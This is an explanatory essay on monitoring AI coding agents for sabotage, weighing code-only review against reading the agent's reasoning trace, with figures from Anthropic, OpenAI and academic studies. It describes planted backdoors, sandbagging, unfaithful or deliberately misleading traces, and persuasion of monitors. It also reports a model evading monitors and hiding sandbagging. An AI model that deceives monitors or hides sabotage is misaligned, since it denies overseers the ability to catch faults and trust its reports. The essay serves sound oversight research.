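Suppose the code alone puts the probability of sabotage at 50% (all numbers here are invented). The trace then gives an innocent explanation for the suspicious line, of a kind that appears in 80% of honest traces. If the monitor uses an estimate that only 10% of saboteurs would write one, it divides the odds of sabotage by eight and the probability falls to 11%. But if saboteurs write such explanations as often as honest models do, the explanation is not evidence either way, and the probability should have stayed at 50%. The true share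 of saboteurs who would write one is hard to estimate because hardly any real saboteurs are on record.

Reading the author's reasoning trace first can also change what a reviewer looks for. If the trace describes the special case at 7,300 grams as a promotional rate, the reviewer may check whether the code applies the promotion correctly. A reviewer who sees only the task and the code has to ask why that number is there.

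Even without the trace, a reviewer still sees the author's statements in comments, variable names and often tests. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) proposes a stricter rule for reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Its reviewer treats everything the contributor wrote as untrusted and checks each claim against the implementation and the surrounding code. The reviewer would not accept a comment that read "agreed promotional rate" unless it found the agreement somewhere else.

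Independence also depends on who the reviewer is. OpenAI's automatic code reviewer is the same underlying model as the agent that writes the code, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, but they can't measure this directly. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to an edit, which was 46% of the time on changes written entirely by the agent and 53% on changes written by people. They interpret this as similar effectiveness. The comparison can't rule out faults that the writer and the reviewer both overlook, and hiding the trace from the reviewer wouldn't help it catch them.

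### Two products that withhold the reasoning

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether to allow each risky action.

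This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call", for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. It also removes the tools' output, mainly because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions.

Before settling on this arrangement, Anthropic tried also giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tools' output. The classifier then did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that a short transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. This result directly supports withholding the author's account, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic doesn't report the size of the drop, and it added both kinds of text at once, so the tools' output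 could have caused all of it.

The classifier let the fewest dangerous actions through when the user's messages were removed as well, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Seeing the task seems more important for a monitor than seeing the agent's explanation.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, then a slower pass re-examines whatever the filter flagged, reasoning before it decides.

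| Test set | Error counted | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. These rates are per action, while METR's experiments score whole runs. If an agent made 100 calls per session that reached the classifier, and errors were independent, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in about a third of sessions. Anthropic can tolerate this because a blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed.

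In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but auto mode's classifier was clearly better than the inattentive approval it replaces. The classifier also improved when Anthropic gave it more facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

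None of this measures whether the classifier can spot a fault in code. Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without running the classifier, because people can review them later through version control. The classifier would therefore never check the faulty parcel function. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous cases, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because of these unchecked edits.

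OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, but its reviewing agent sees different parts of the run. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the tool calls and their output, and the progress updates that the writer shows to the user, but not the writer's private reasoning. The reviewer therefore still reads some of the writer's account of itself, and OpenAI has found cases in which it could be misled into approving commands. It too examines only actions that need special permission, so it does not check ordinary edits to the code.

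Both companies still see a use for reading traces. OpenAI uses the full view, including traces, for its production monitoring, and Anthropic calls the two approaches complementary. Rules about actions can still flag a model that conceals its reasoning, and reading the trace may expose sabotage when the actions look harmless.

### How many faults a reviewer finds

Research on security review offers better evidence about the code itself. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes to nine large software projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all the changes had introduced a security flaw that somebody later fixed, and a few were attempted repairs that had left a flaw in place. The models had access to the whole repository and the author's short description of the change, but not to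 the project's history or the web. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 judged this against a reference explanation based on public security records.

Grok 4.6 found 78% of the flaws, and GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three in four. The weakest model, MiniMax M3, found 33%. Even combined, the eight models missed 23 of the 265 flaws. Some reviews were cheap, and Opus 5.5 took 1.4 minutes and cost 44 cents per change on average.

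These catch rates are hard to use without a false alarm rate. Every change in the main test contained a flaw, and Grok reported at least one problem in 260 of the 265. When Grok reviewed versions with the flaw repaired, its average number of reported problems fell by only 4%. Some of those reports may describe other real bugs, but a company that sent every change with a reported problem to a human reviewer would probably send nearly all of them.

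Chen and colleagues measured false alarms as well as detections. They built most of their malicious pull requests from real security patches, either by reversing a protection or by leaving out one part of the repair. Their own reviewing system, PRGuard, blocked 43 of 63 malicious requests when it ran on GPT-5.5 and 49 when it ran on DeepSeek v4-pro. It also blocked 5 of 50 harmless requests with GPT-5.5 and 4 with DeepSeek.

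The DeepSeek version's figures work out to a catch rate of 78% and a false alarm rate of 8%. At those rates, the company in the earlier example, with 10 sabotaged submissions out of 10,000, would get about 800 false flags and 8 real ones. The harmless requests were all security fixes, which may look more suspicious than ordinary work. The false alarm rate could therefore be lower in everyday use, but it would have to be much lower for people to review every flag.

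Reviewers often notice that something is wrong without understanding what it is. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues analysed, the model reported a problem in a file containing the flaw, but not the flaw itself. Chen and colleagues found the same with CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, which blocked 24 of 31 malicious requests but identified the vulnerability in 16. In one real project, a reviewer objected to how a page displayed secrets, but the dangerous fault was a missing check that let users reach other people's projects.

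The harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on who acts on it. A person sent to the right file may find the real fault even if the diagnosis is wrong. But if the report goes back to the agent that wrote the code, a dishonest agent can fix the reported problem and leave the planted fault in place.

These results are hard to apply to sabotage because the flaws in Yang and colleagues' test were accidents, while a saboteur can choose a kind of flaw that reviewers are bad at finding. The eight models found nearly three in four memory errors on average, but only about half of the logic errors. They found about seven in ten flaws whose cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten of those whose cause spanned five or more. PRGuard had a similar weakness. With either model, it identified the problem in all 37 cases where the request visibly removed a protection, but in only 3 of the 7 where the problem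 was an incomplete repair.

A planted fault could also be easier to find than an accidental one, since few honest programmers would write a special case for 7,300 grams. But a capable saboteur would presumably avoid anything so odd, so the scores on accidental flaws probably overstate how often sabotage would be caught.

But code-only review is improving quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol found 56% of the flaws in Yang and colleagues' test, and GPT-6 Sol found 76% with the same tools and effort setting. A better code-only monitor misses fewer flaws, so reading the trace can catch fewer additional ones, although the models that write the code are improving too.

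The reviewer's settings also matter. When Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenAI's security plugin, it found 8 points fewer, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Opus 5.5 found 8 points more inside Anthropic's security tool, at about ten times the cost. OpenAI chose to make its general code reviewer quiet, because developers stop using a noisy one. Trębacz and colleagues want it to raise a problem only if

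P × saving > cost of checking + (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

where P is the probability that the problem is real. Suppose checking takes two hours and a false alarm wastes one more. A bug that would cost five hours is worth raising only if P is above 50%, but a backdoor that would cost 1,000 hours is worth raising at 0.3%. A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs will therefore keep quiet about many suspicions that a sabotage monitor should pass on.

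### What tests, scanners and running the code add

A company that ignores the trace can run the code as well as have a model read it. The courier's four tests would reject `return 3 + grams // 500`, because two of the weights they use, 500 and 10,000 grams, are exact multiples of 500.

The backdoor at 7,300 grams passes the same tests. If no parcel weighs more than 30,000 grams, the company could compare the function with a separately written pricing rule at every possible weight in about a second. Testing 1,000 random weights would find the backdoor only about 3% of the time. If the trigger were a particular 64-bit number, trying every value at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Even then, many testing tools report which lines never ran, which here would include the line that returns 2.

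Static analysis scans source code without running it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes CodeQL, a GitHub tool that uses taint analysis to follow untrusted data from where it enters a program to where it could do damage. This works well for faults that fit a known pattern, but CodeQL has no rule about courier prices, so it would not flag the parcel function. Chen and colleagues compared reviewers on 31 malicious requests. CodeQL's standard security queries applied to 21 of them and found none of the planted vulnerabilities. Many of those vulnerabilities involved a missing check, which leaves no line of code for a scanner to match. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examines systems that try to overcome such limits by combining a language model with CodeQL or a similar tool.

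Running the code can also settle whether a suspected fault is real. Yang and colleagues confirmed most of the flaws in their study by running the software on the same input before the change, after it, and after the repair, and requiring that only the middle version fail. A reviewer that can test its own suspicions this way should report fewer wrong ones to people. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code.

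### Finding the fault without proving intent

The main objection to judging the code alone is that the same line, such as `return 3 + grams // 500`, could be a deliberate fault or an honest mistake.

Supporters can reply that the reviewer only has to find the fault. Whether the fault is deliberate or accidental, the customer pays a euro too much, and correcting the line ends the harm. Anthropic takes this view of auto mode. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, from overeagerness to a goal of its own, and the defence against all four is to block the action.

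This reply changes what counts as a false alarm. Suppose that 300 of the example company's honest submissions contain faults as serious as the 10 planted ones, and that a reviewer finds 70% of both kinds. It reports 210 honest mistakes and 7 acts of sabotage. In an experiment on sabotage monitoring, the 210 would count as false alarms, a rate of 2.1%, but the company would want to fix all of them. Experiments that score code-only monitors on sabotage alone can therefore understate how useful those monitors are to a company that also cares about bugs.

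But the reply fails when the right response to a fault depends on why it is there. If the company thinks all 217 faults are mistakes, it will fix them and keep using the model. If it knew that 7 were deliberate, it would stop using the model and re-examine everything else the model had written. That is also its best chance of finding the 3 planted faults that the reviewer missed.

Intent also matters when a team has more faults than it can fix. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments, so nearly half the comments led to no change, rightly or wrongly. A team should fix planted faults first, because somebody may already know how to exploit them.

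In other cases the code contains no fault a reviewer could point to. A model that deliberately does mediocre research may never write a wrong line. A function that sends customers' addresses to another company could be a leak or a requested feature, and only the instructions can show which. Even with the instructions, it is hard to tell. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

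A large amount of code can provide some evidence of intent. Suppose honest models make a certain pricing error in 1% of tasks, and one model makes it in 12 tasks out of 200. At a 1% error rate, chance would produce that many errors about once in a million times. The model might still be bad at rounding, so the company would want to know whether the errors cluster where they benefit someone or where the tests are weakest. A single planted fault leaves no such pattern, so evidence of intent would have to come from somewhere else, such as the trace.

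## Whether planning a backdoor has to show in the written reasoning

A monitor can find a model's intent to sabotage code in its reasoning trace only if the model wrote it there. Models have sometimes written out such plans, but this does not show that they have to, and some researchers think nobody should rely on them doing so.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, object to treating a trace as an explanation of what the model did. Their concern is faithfulness, meaning how far the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model adds the special case at 7,300 grams to the courier's function, and its trace explains that the courier runs a promotion at that weight. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

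- **Causal relevance:** the stated steps matter. If the model would write the same line after someone changed "promotion" to "no promotion" in its trace, that step does no work.
- **Causal dependence:** the result comes from the stated reasons and not from something else, such as a hidden instruction.
- **Completeness:** the trace includes every important cause, though not every internal calculation.
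- **Soundness:** the reasoning is correct by the usual standards. They apply this one loosely, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

Completeness matters most for catching sabotage. A trace could describe the rounding rule accurately and still omit why the model picked a weight that the tests don't cover.

Barez and colleagues think researchers neglect this problem. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces, and 217 of them built methods or safety arguments that would fail if the traces were unfaithful.

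In Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Greenblatt, Westover and Finnveden raise a second worry, that some future model designs could quickly make traces much harder to monitor because the models could do far more of their reasoning internally.

These worries concern different conditions in Davies and Bearman's five-condition chain. A model that reasons internally fails the first condition because it no longer needs the trace. Drift into a private shorthand violates the second, readability, and Barez and colleagues' objection concerns the third, faithfulness.

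An early failure undermines every later step, so one fault in a model can lower several measurements at once. Davies and Bearman therefore look for the earliest failure. If a monitor catches a smaller share of sabotage because the model has stopped writing down its plans, a better monitor may not help.

### When the work has to pass through text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the last layer's results can get back to the first layer only as a token, which the model reads on its next pass. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows therefore has to go through text.

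The limit applies to consecutive steps, not to total work. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, but a machine can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds. Other problems can't be split up as well to run in parallel, and if widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, planning a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes is one of them.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this limit into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path through it. Many circuits can compute the same function f, so they take the shallowest:

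Depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

They exclude enormous circuits, because a table listing the right output for every possible input would make any function look shallow. They then mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as the tokens. These points form the set U, and f_u is the function that computes point u from the readable points before it.

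opaque serial depth = maximum, over u in U, of Depth(f_u)

A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output is 9 operations deep. The first layer contributes 2 because it multiplies and then applies a threshold. The second contributes 4 because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies a threshold. The output contributes 3 because it multiplies and then adds in two rounds.

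Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth from the model's design. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, or 11,662 at the longest text the model supports. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, but each token the model writes gives it another full pass, so a 100-token trace raises the bound to more than a million.

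Each of these operations is much smaller than a step in an argument. A 28-layer model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analysed has a bound of 4,096 operations, or about 146 per layer. Nobody has shown how many operations one thought takes, so the depth can't be converted into a number of hidden thoughts and is more useful for comparing designs. In this table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the layers, T the number of tokens and R the number of reasoning steps.

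| Design | What people can read | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer reasoning in text | Every token | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Every token | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer reasoning in internal numbers | Only the input and the answer | L × R × (log T + log D) |
| Model with an unreadable memory kept between tasks | Tokens but not the memory | No limit in these terms |

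The second design can carry a calculation from token to token without writing it down, and the third does all its reasoning that way. A model with either design could plan at length without leaving a readable record.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a version of Gemma, drafts many tokens together and revises them over repeated steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model if people can't interpret the intermediate drafts, and 1.1 times if they can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate text alone, but they acknowledge that deciding what counts as readable involves judgement.

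*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), also from Redwood, introduces a practical version of the measure. The paper finds that, in models outsiders can examine, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years, which is reassuring. This version deliberately ignores ordinary later training, so a model's depth would not change if training taught it to leave its plans out of the trace.

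### How much planning a fault takes

The courier's correct pricing line is `return 2 + (grams + 499) // 500`. If the courier had tested it only on parcels of 1 and 501 grams, a version with 599 in place of 499 would pass both tests but overcharge by a euro at one weight in five. A model could plausibly choose that digit in the same forward pass that writes it, with no planning in the reasoning trace.

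The courier's actual tests also include 500 and 10,000 grams, so changing any single digit in the line makes at least one test fail. A saboteur needs something more elaborate, such as a condition that no test triggers. A weight of 7,300 grams is easy to find for this toy function, but in a large project the condition has to avoid hundreds of tests, occur when the saboteur wants it to, and look as though it belongs in the code. Each choice limits the next, so the planning is more likely to take several passes and show in the written reasoning.

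This is the best reason to expect complex sabotage to show in the trace, but the argument is about computation in general, and nobody has measured how many consecutive steps it takes to plan a backdoor. A model that has read thousands of vulnerable programs might recall a suitable flaw instead of working one out. Barez and colleagues describe models reaching correct answers through memorised patterns while the trace describes a different method.

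The planning could also rely on text outside the reasoning trace. An agent can work out what to do next partly by running the tests, reading the results and trying several edits. A reasoning-only monitor would miss these steps, which are visible to a full-view monitor.

A more serious gap is that the model may have to write down its working but not its motive. A saboteur looking for an untested weight has to work out which weights the tests cover, but so does a careful engineer who wants to add a missing test. The decision to cheat the customer is simple enough to make in a single forward pass, without written reasoning. A monitor may therefore find the steps of the plan in the trace and still have to infer their purpose.

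Even so, sabotage is harder to hide when a company both reads the trace and checks the code. Redwood's proposal notes that a model could do obvious harm with little reasoning if nobody watched its actions, and could plan something subtle if nobody could read its reasoning. Simple faults are easier to catch in the code, and faults subtle enough to escape notice there probably take more written planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models struggled to evade monitors on tasks they could do well only with a trace.

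How much this helps depends on how well the code is checked. If the courier has only two tests, the one-digit fault gets through without planning. A company with weak tests therefore can't assume that the most damaging sabotage will be the most visible in the trace.

### Three kinds of unfaithful trace

Even when a model has to write something, the text may not describe the computation that matters. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this can happen, each with its own test.

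| What is wrong with the trace | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| It justifies an answer the model had already settled on | Add a cue that changes the answer | The trace doesn't mention the cue |
| It supports a hidden computation without describing it | Remove or alter steps | The answer stays the same |
| It carries encoded content | Reword it and keep the meaning | Performance drops |

After-the-fact justification has the most evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem given with a hint that the answer was 4. The model produced a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the hint to make up an intermediate value that fit. In another experiment, where the prompt included an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

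These percentages depend on the test. Barez and colleagues also cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues in reply that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Barez and colleagues accept that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

This problem particularly affects simple sabotage. If a model can choose a wrong digit without reasoning in text, it can fill the trace with an ordinary explanation of rounding. A conditional fault leaves less room for this because the model has to use some of the text to work out the fault, but it could still make up a reason for the condition.

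Text can also support a computation that it doesn't describe. Some models solve problems they would otherwise fail when they can first produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. The extra tokens give a model more room for parallel work but don't lengthen the chain of consecutive steps, because a fixed row of dots carries no result from one pass to the next. Filler might therefore help with sabotage that requires many simultaneous checks, but not with a plan in which each step depends on the last.

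Editing a reasoning trace to test whether the model relied on it gives results that are hard to interpret. In an example from Barez and colleagues, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. The model might have ignored the step all along, or it might have reached the answer another way once the step was gone. If the answer does change, it may be because the edited trace looks unlike anything the model would write. Getting the same code after removing a suspicious sentence would therefore not show that the sentence was harmless.

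Encoded content is the greatest threat to the argument that planning complex sabotage has to show in the written reasoning. A model that could hide its reasoning in its choice of words could plan at length in a trace that read like routine debugging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in theory do this undetectably, and expect that enough training to do it would eventually succeed. OpenAI has seen no evidence of such encoding in GPT-6 Astra.

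No single test covers all three problems, so Davies and Bearman ask developers to run a set of tests before and after the later stages of training. They report that Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggest that Astra's reasoning is less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios.

### Useful without being fully faithful

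A monitor can be useful even if the written reasoning doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour. Suppose a model reveals its plan in 3 of 10 sabotaged runs and writes an innocent account in the other 7. Anyone who relied on those traces to explain the model's behaviour would usually be wrong, but a monitor could still catch the 3 runs. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use traces for monitoring, and note that a monitor benefits as long as some information about malicious intent appears in the text.

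Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried to measure how informative models' explanations are. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a similar question with one or two details changed. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, then

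normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. In the experiments, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% across models. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one question, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

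Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer were nearly as useful, with a gain of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanations. The difference suggests that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't, but it is only 2 to 4 points. A capable monitor that sees only the code can also come up with reasons for what it sees, so an explanation from the model that wrote the code might add less than the full gain suggests. Sabotage could be different, because an outsider would struggle to guess a hidden motive.

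These experiments used medical, business and ethical questions on which the models had no clear reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues leave open how the results relate to models that actively hide their reasoning. The experiments also measured the average case, while a company looking for 10 planted faults among 10,000 submissions cares about rare cases.

The results are still relevant to simple sabotage, because the explanations were informative even though a model can answer a short yes-or-no question without a long written plan. Simple sabotage may therefore show up in a model's written reasoning even when the model doesn't need to write about it. This is weaker protection than if the writing were necessary, because the model could leave it out and still do the task.

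### How well models control what they write

Controllability is how far a model can shape its reasoning trace on request while still doing the task. Davies and Bearman mention work by Yueh-Han and colleagues from March 2026 suggesting that models struggle with this. The companies' later measurements vary:

| Model | Compared with | Reported change in controllability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | From 16.1% to 60.9% |
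| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Mythos Preview | Slight increase with the best prompt |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No higher after adjusting for trace length |

The percentages for Astra come from Forkast. The other two rows come from Davies and Bearman, who also quote OpenAI as calling Astra's score "substantially higher" than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking. The companies used their own tests, so the table can't show which model has the most control.

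None of these figures measures how often models conceal their reasoning. Davies and Bearman point out that a model that can control its reasoning well would still have to choose to hide something, and finish the task while hiding it. They think a model probably needs this control to produce deliberately misleading traces. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, provided the testers tried hard enough to find the limit of the model's control.

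A model's greater control over its written reasoning matters more for simple sabotage than for complex backdoors. If a model can choose a wrong digit without reasoning in writing, it can omit the choice without making the sabotage harder. With a complex backdoor, it has to leave out the incriminating parts but keep the steps the plan depends on. It might still do this by describing those steps as ordinary testing, since the written reasoning doesn't have to include the motive.

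OpenAI says that Astra's trace is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. In one evaluation quoted by Gizmodo, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its trace could lead it to shorten the trace disproportionately. A short trace is suspicious only if the model usually writes a longer one for that task, so a monitor would need to know the usual length.

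According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reports that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded". The press has reported that Astra uses a looped design, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Running the layers ten times would allow about ten times as many consecutive computation steps between tokens.

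Outsiders can't currently check how much of the change comes from the design. Redwood Research wants companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and to have a third party verify it. The third party might not need to see the design if it could interview staff and staff had a way to report false claims. Companies could also report whether a new design improves a model's ability without written reasoning more than its overall ability. This second measure is more relevant to monitoring for sabotage because it shows which tasks a model can do without writing anything.

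OpenAI infers from the lack of encoded reasoning that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". This fits the argument from serial depth. A model that can't hide long reasoning in its text can conceal only the work it can do internally. But models can do more and more work internally, so a backdoor that needed written planning last year may not need any now. OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra can now plan a backdoor without writing out its reasoning.

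OpenAI's sandbagging test is a good example of simple sabotage, since choosing a wrong answer takes almost no planning. GPT-5.6 Sol's trace nearly always revealed the sandbagging, but Astra's seldom did. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently revealed it out of habit, and most of that habit disappeared within one model generation.

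## How a plausible explanation misleads a monitor

If a model such as GPT-6 Astra leaves its plan out of the trace, a full-view monitor can still do at least as well as a code-only monitor, because it also sees the code. It does worse only if reading the trace stops it from flagging code that it would otherwise have flagged. In theory this should never happen, because the monitor can always ignore the trace.

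### Why extra evidence should never hurt

A monitor has to decide whether to flag a submission or let it through. Write c for the task and code, r for the trace, y for the hidden label, and u(a, y) for how well decision a turns out when the label is y. E stands for the expected value given what the monitor has seen. The best results the monitor can expect are

without the trace: max over a of E[u(a, y) | c]

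with the trace: average over r of ( max over a of E[u(a, y) | c, r] )

The best monitor that reads both the code and the reasoning trace does at least as well as the best monitor that reads only the code, because it can ignore the trace and make the same decisions. By the same argument, it catches at least as much sabotage at any given false alarm rate.

In an invented case, 100 submissions contain the same odd line, and 20 of them are sabotage. Reviewing a submission takes an hour and always uncovers sabotage, while each missed act of sabotage wastes ten hours. The code-only monitor can't distinguish the submissions, so it flags them all, because reviewing them takes 100 hours and letting them all through would waste 200.

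When the monitor also reads the traces, it finds an innocent explanation for the line in 60 of the 80 honest ones. The value of reading the traces depends on how many of the 20 saboteurs offer the same explanation. The trusting monitor in this table always assumes that only 2 do.

| Saboteurs who offer the explanation | Code-only monitor | Ideal full-view monitor | Trusting full-view monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
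| 2 of 20 | 100 hours | 58 hours | 58 hours |
| 15 of 20 | 100 hours | 100 hours | 175 hours |

In the first row, both full-view monitors let through the 62 submissions with an explanation and send the other 38 to reviewers. The two saboteurs among the 62 account for a loss of 20 hours. In the second row, the ideal monitor treats the explanation as uninformative and flags every submission, as the code-only monitor does. The trusting monitor lets 75 submissions through and misses 15 saboteurs.

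The guarantee covers the average result, not each case. Even the ideal monitor in the first row misses two saboteurs that the code-only monitor would have caught, yet it is still right to read the traces. So one case where a trace misled a monitor doesn't prove that the monitor should stop reading traces. The guarantee also depends on the monitor having the right probabilities.

### What the trace contains and what the monitor extracts

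Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate the information in a trace from a monitor's ability to use it. They define uplift as the accuracy of an ideal reasoning-only monitor minus that of an ideal monitor that sees only the task, so the code plays no part in the comparison. They prove that

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

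X is the task, Z is the trace, and Y is the property the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code cheats its tests. I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the task. If it is 0.02 nats, even an ideal monitor gains at most 20 percentage points. If it is above 0.5 nats, the limit exceeds 100 points and no longer rules anything out.

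A trace can contain a lot of information about the code and none about sabotage. With O for the model's output, Anwar and colleagues split the information as follows:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

If the model used the trace for the courier's function only to choose variable names and decide to use integer division, the trace would add to the last term and leave the middle term at zero. A model may therefore need its written reasoning to do the task even when that reasoning doesn't help a monitor at all.

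Real monitors also fall short of the ideal one. Anwar and colleagues show that

accuracy lost ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the model's output from the trace. It would be large if the trace were written in a private code. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges an output it can see. Both are zero when the monitor's probabilities match the true ones. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which have little ability to hide meaning in their text. They count a monitor distracted by a misleading justification as an example of elicitation error. Using the same model to write the trace and monitor it removes the information gap but not the elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to shrink as monitors become more capable and get more time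 to reason.

This framework only partly fits a full-view monitor. Such a monitor has the code, so it doesn't need to predict the output, and only the elicitation error remains. But in the equations, the judgement of an output depends only on the task and the output, so the framework can't explain why a monitor would judge the same code differently after reading an excuse.

The framework does help to show which monitors are at risk of being misled. It assumes that the property in question depends only on the task and the output, so an ideal code-only monitor would learn nothing more from the trace. A trace helps a monitor find a fault only if the monitor can't find it in the code unaided, and such a monitor is probably also bad at noticing when the trace misdescribes the code. But even an ideal monitor could learn about intent from the trace, because the code may not show whether a fault was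 deliberate.

### Believing the author and forgetting the code

A monitor can go wrong by accepting the agent's account of what was allowed. If the trace mentions a promotional rate at 7,300 grams, the monitor treats the promotion as part of the courier's task and concludes that the code does what it should. The rest of its reasoning may be sound. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in Claude Code's auto mode were also of this type, even though the classifier had no prose from the agent to mislead it.

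A monitor can also score the explanation instead of the code. A model might explain at length in its trace why prices have to round up, get all the arithmetic right, and then write `return 3 + grams // 500`. The trace contains no false statement about the task. A monitor that rewards careful, relevant reasoning may give the submission a low suspicion score without working out what the function charges for 500 grams. Experimenters could test for this by attaching the same trace to a correct function and a faulty one. If the two scores hardly differ, the monitor is mostly judging the trace.

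*Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring* (ICLR 2026) reports that monitors approved harmful actions more often when they could read the reasoning of agents that argued for those actions.

### Anthropic's rerun of its monitors

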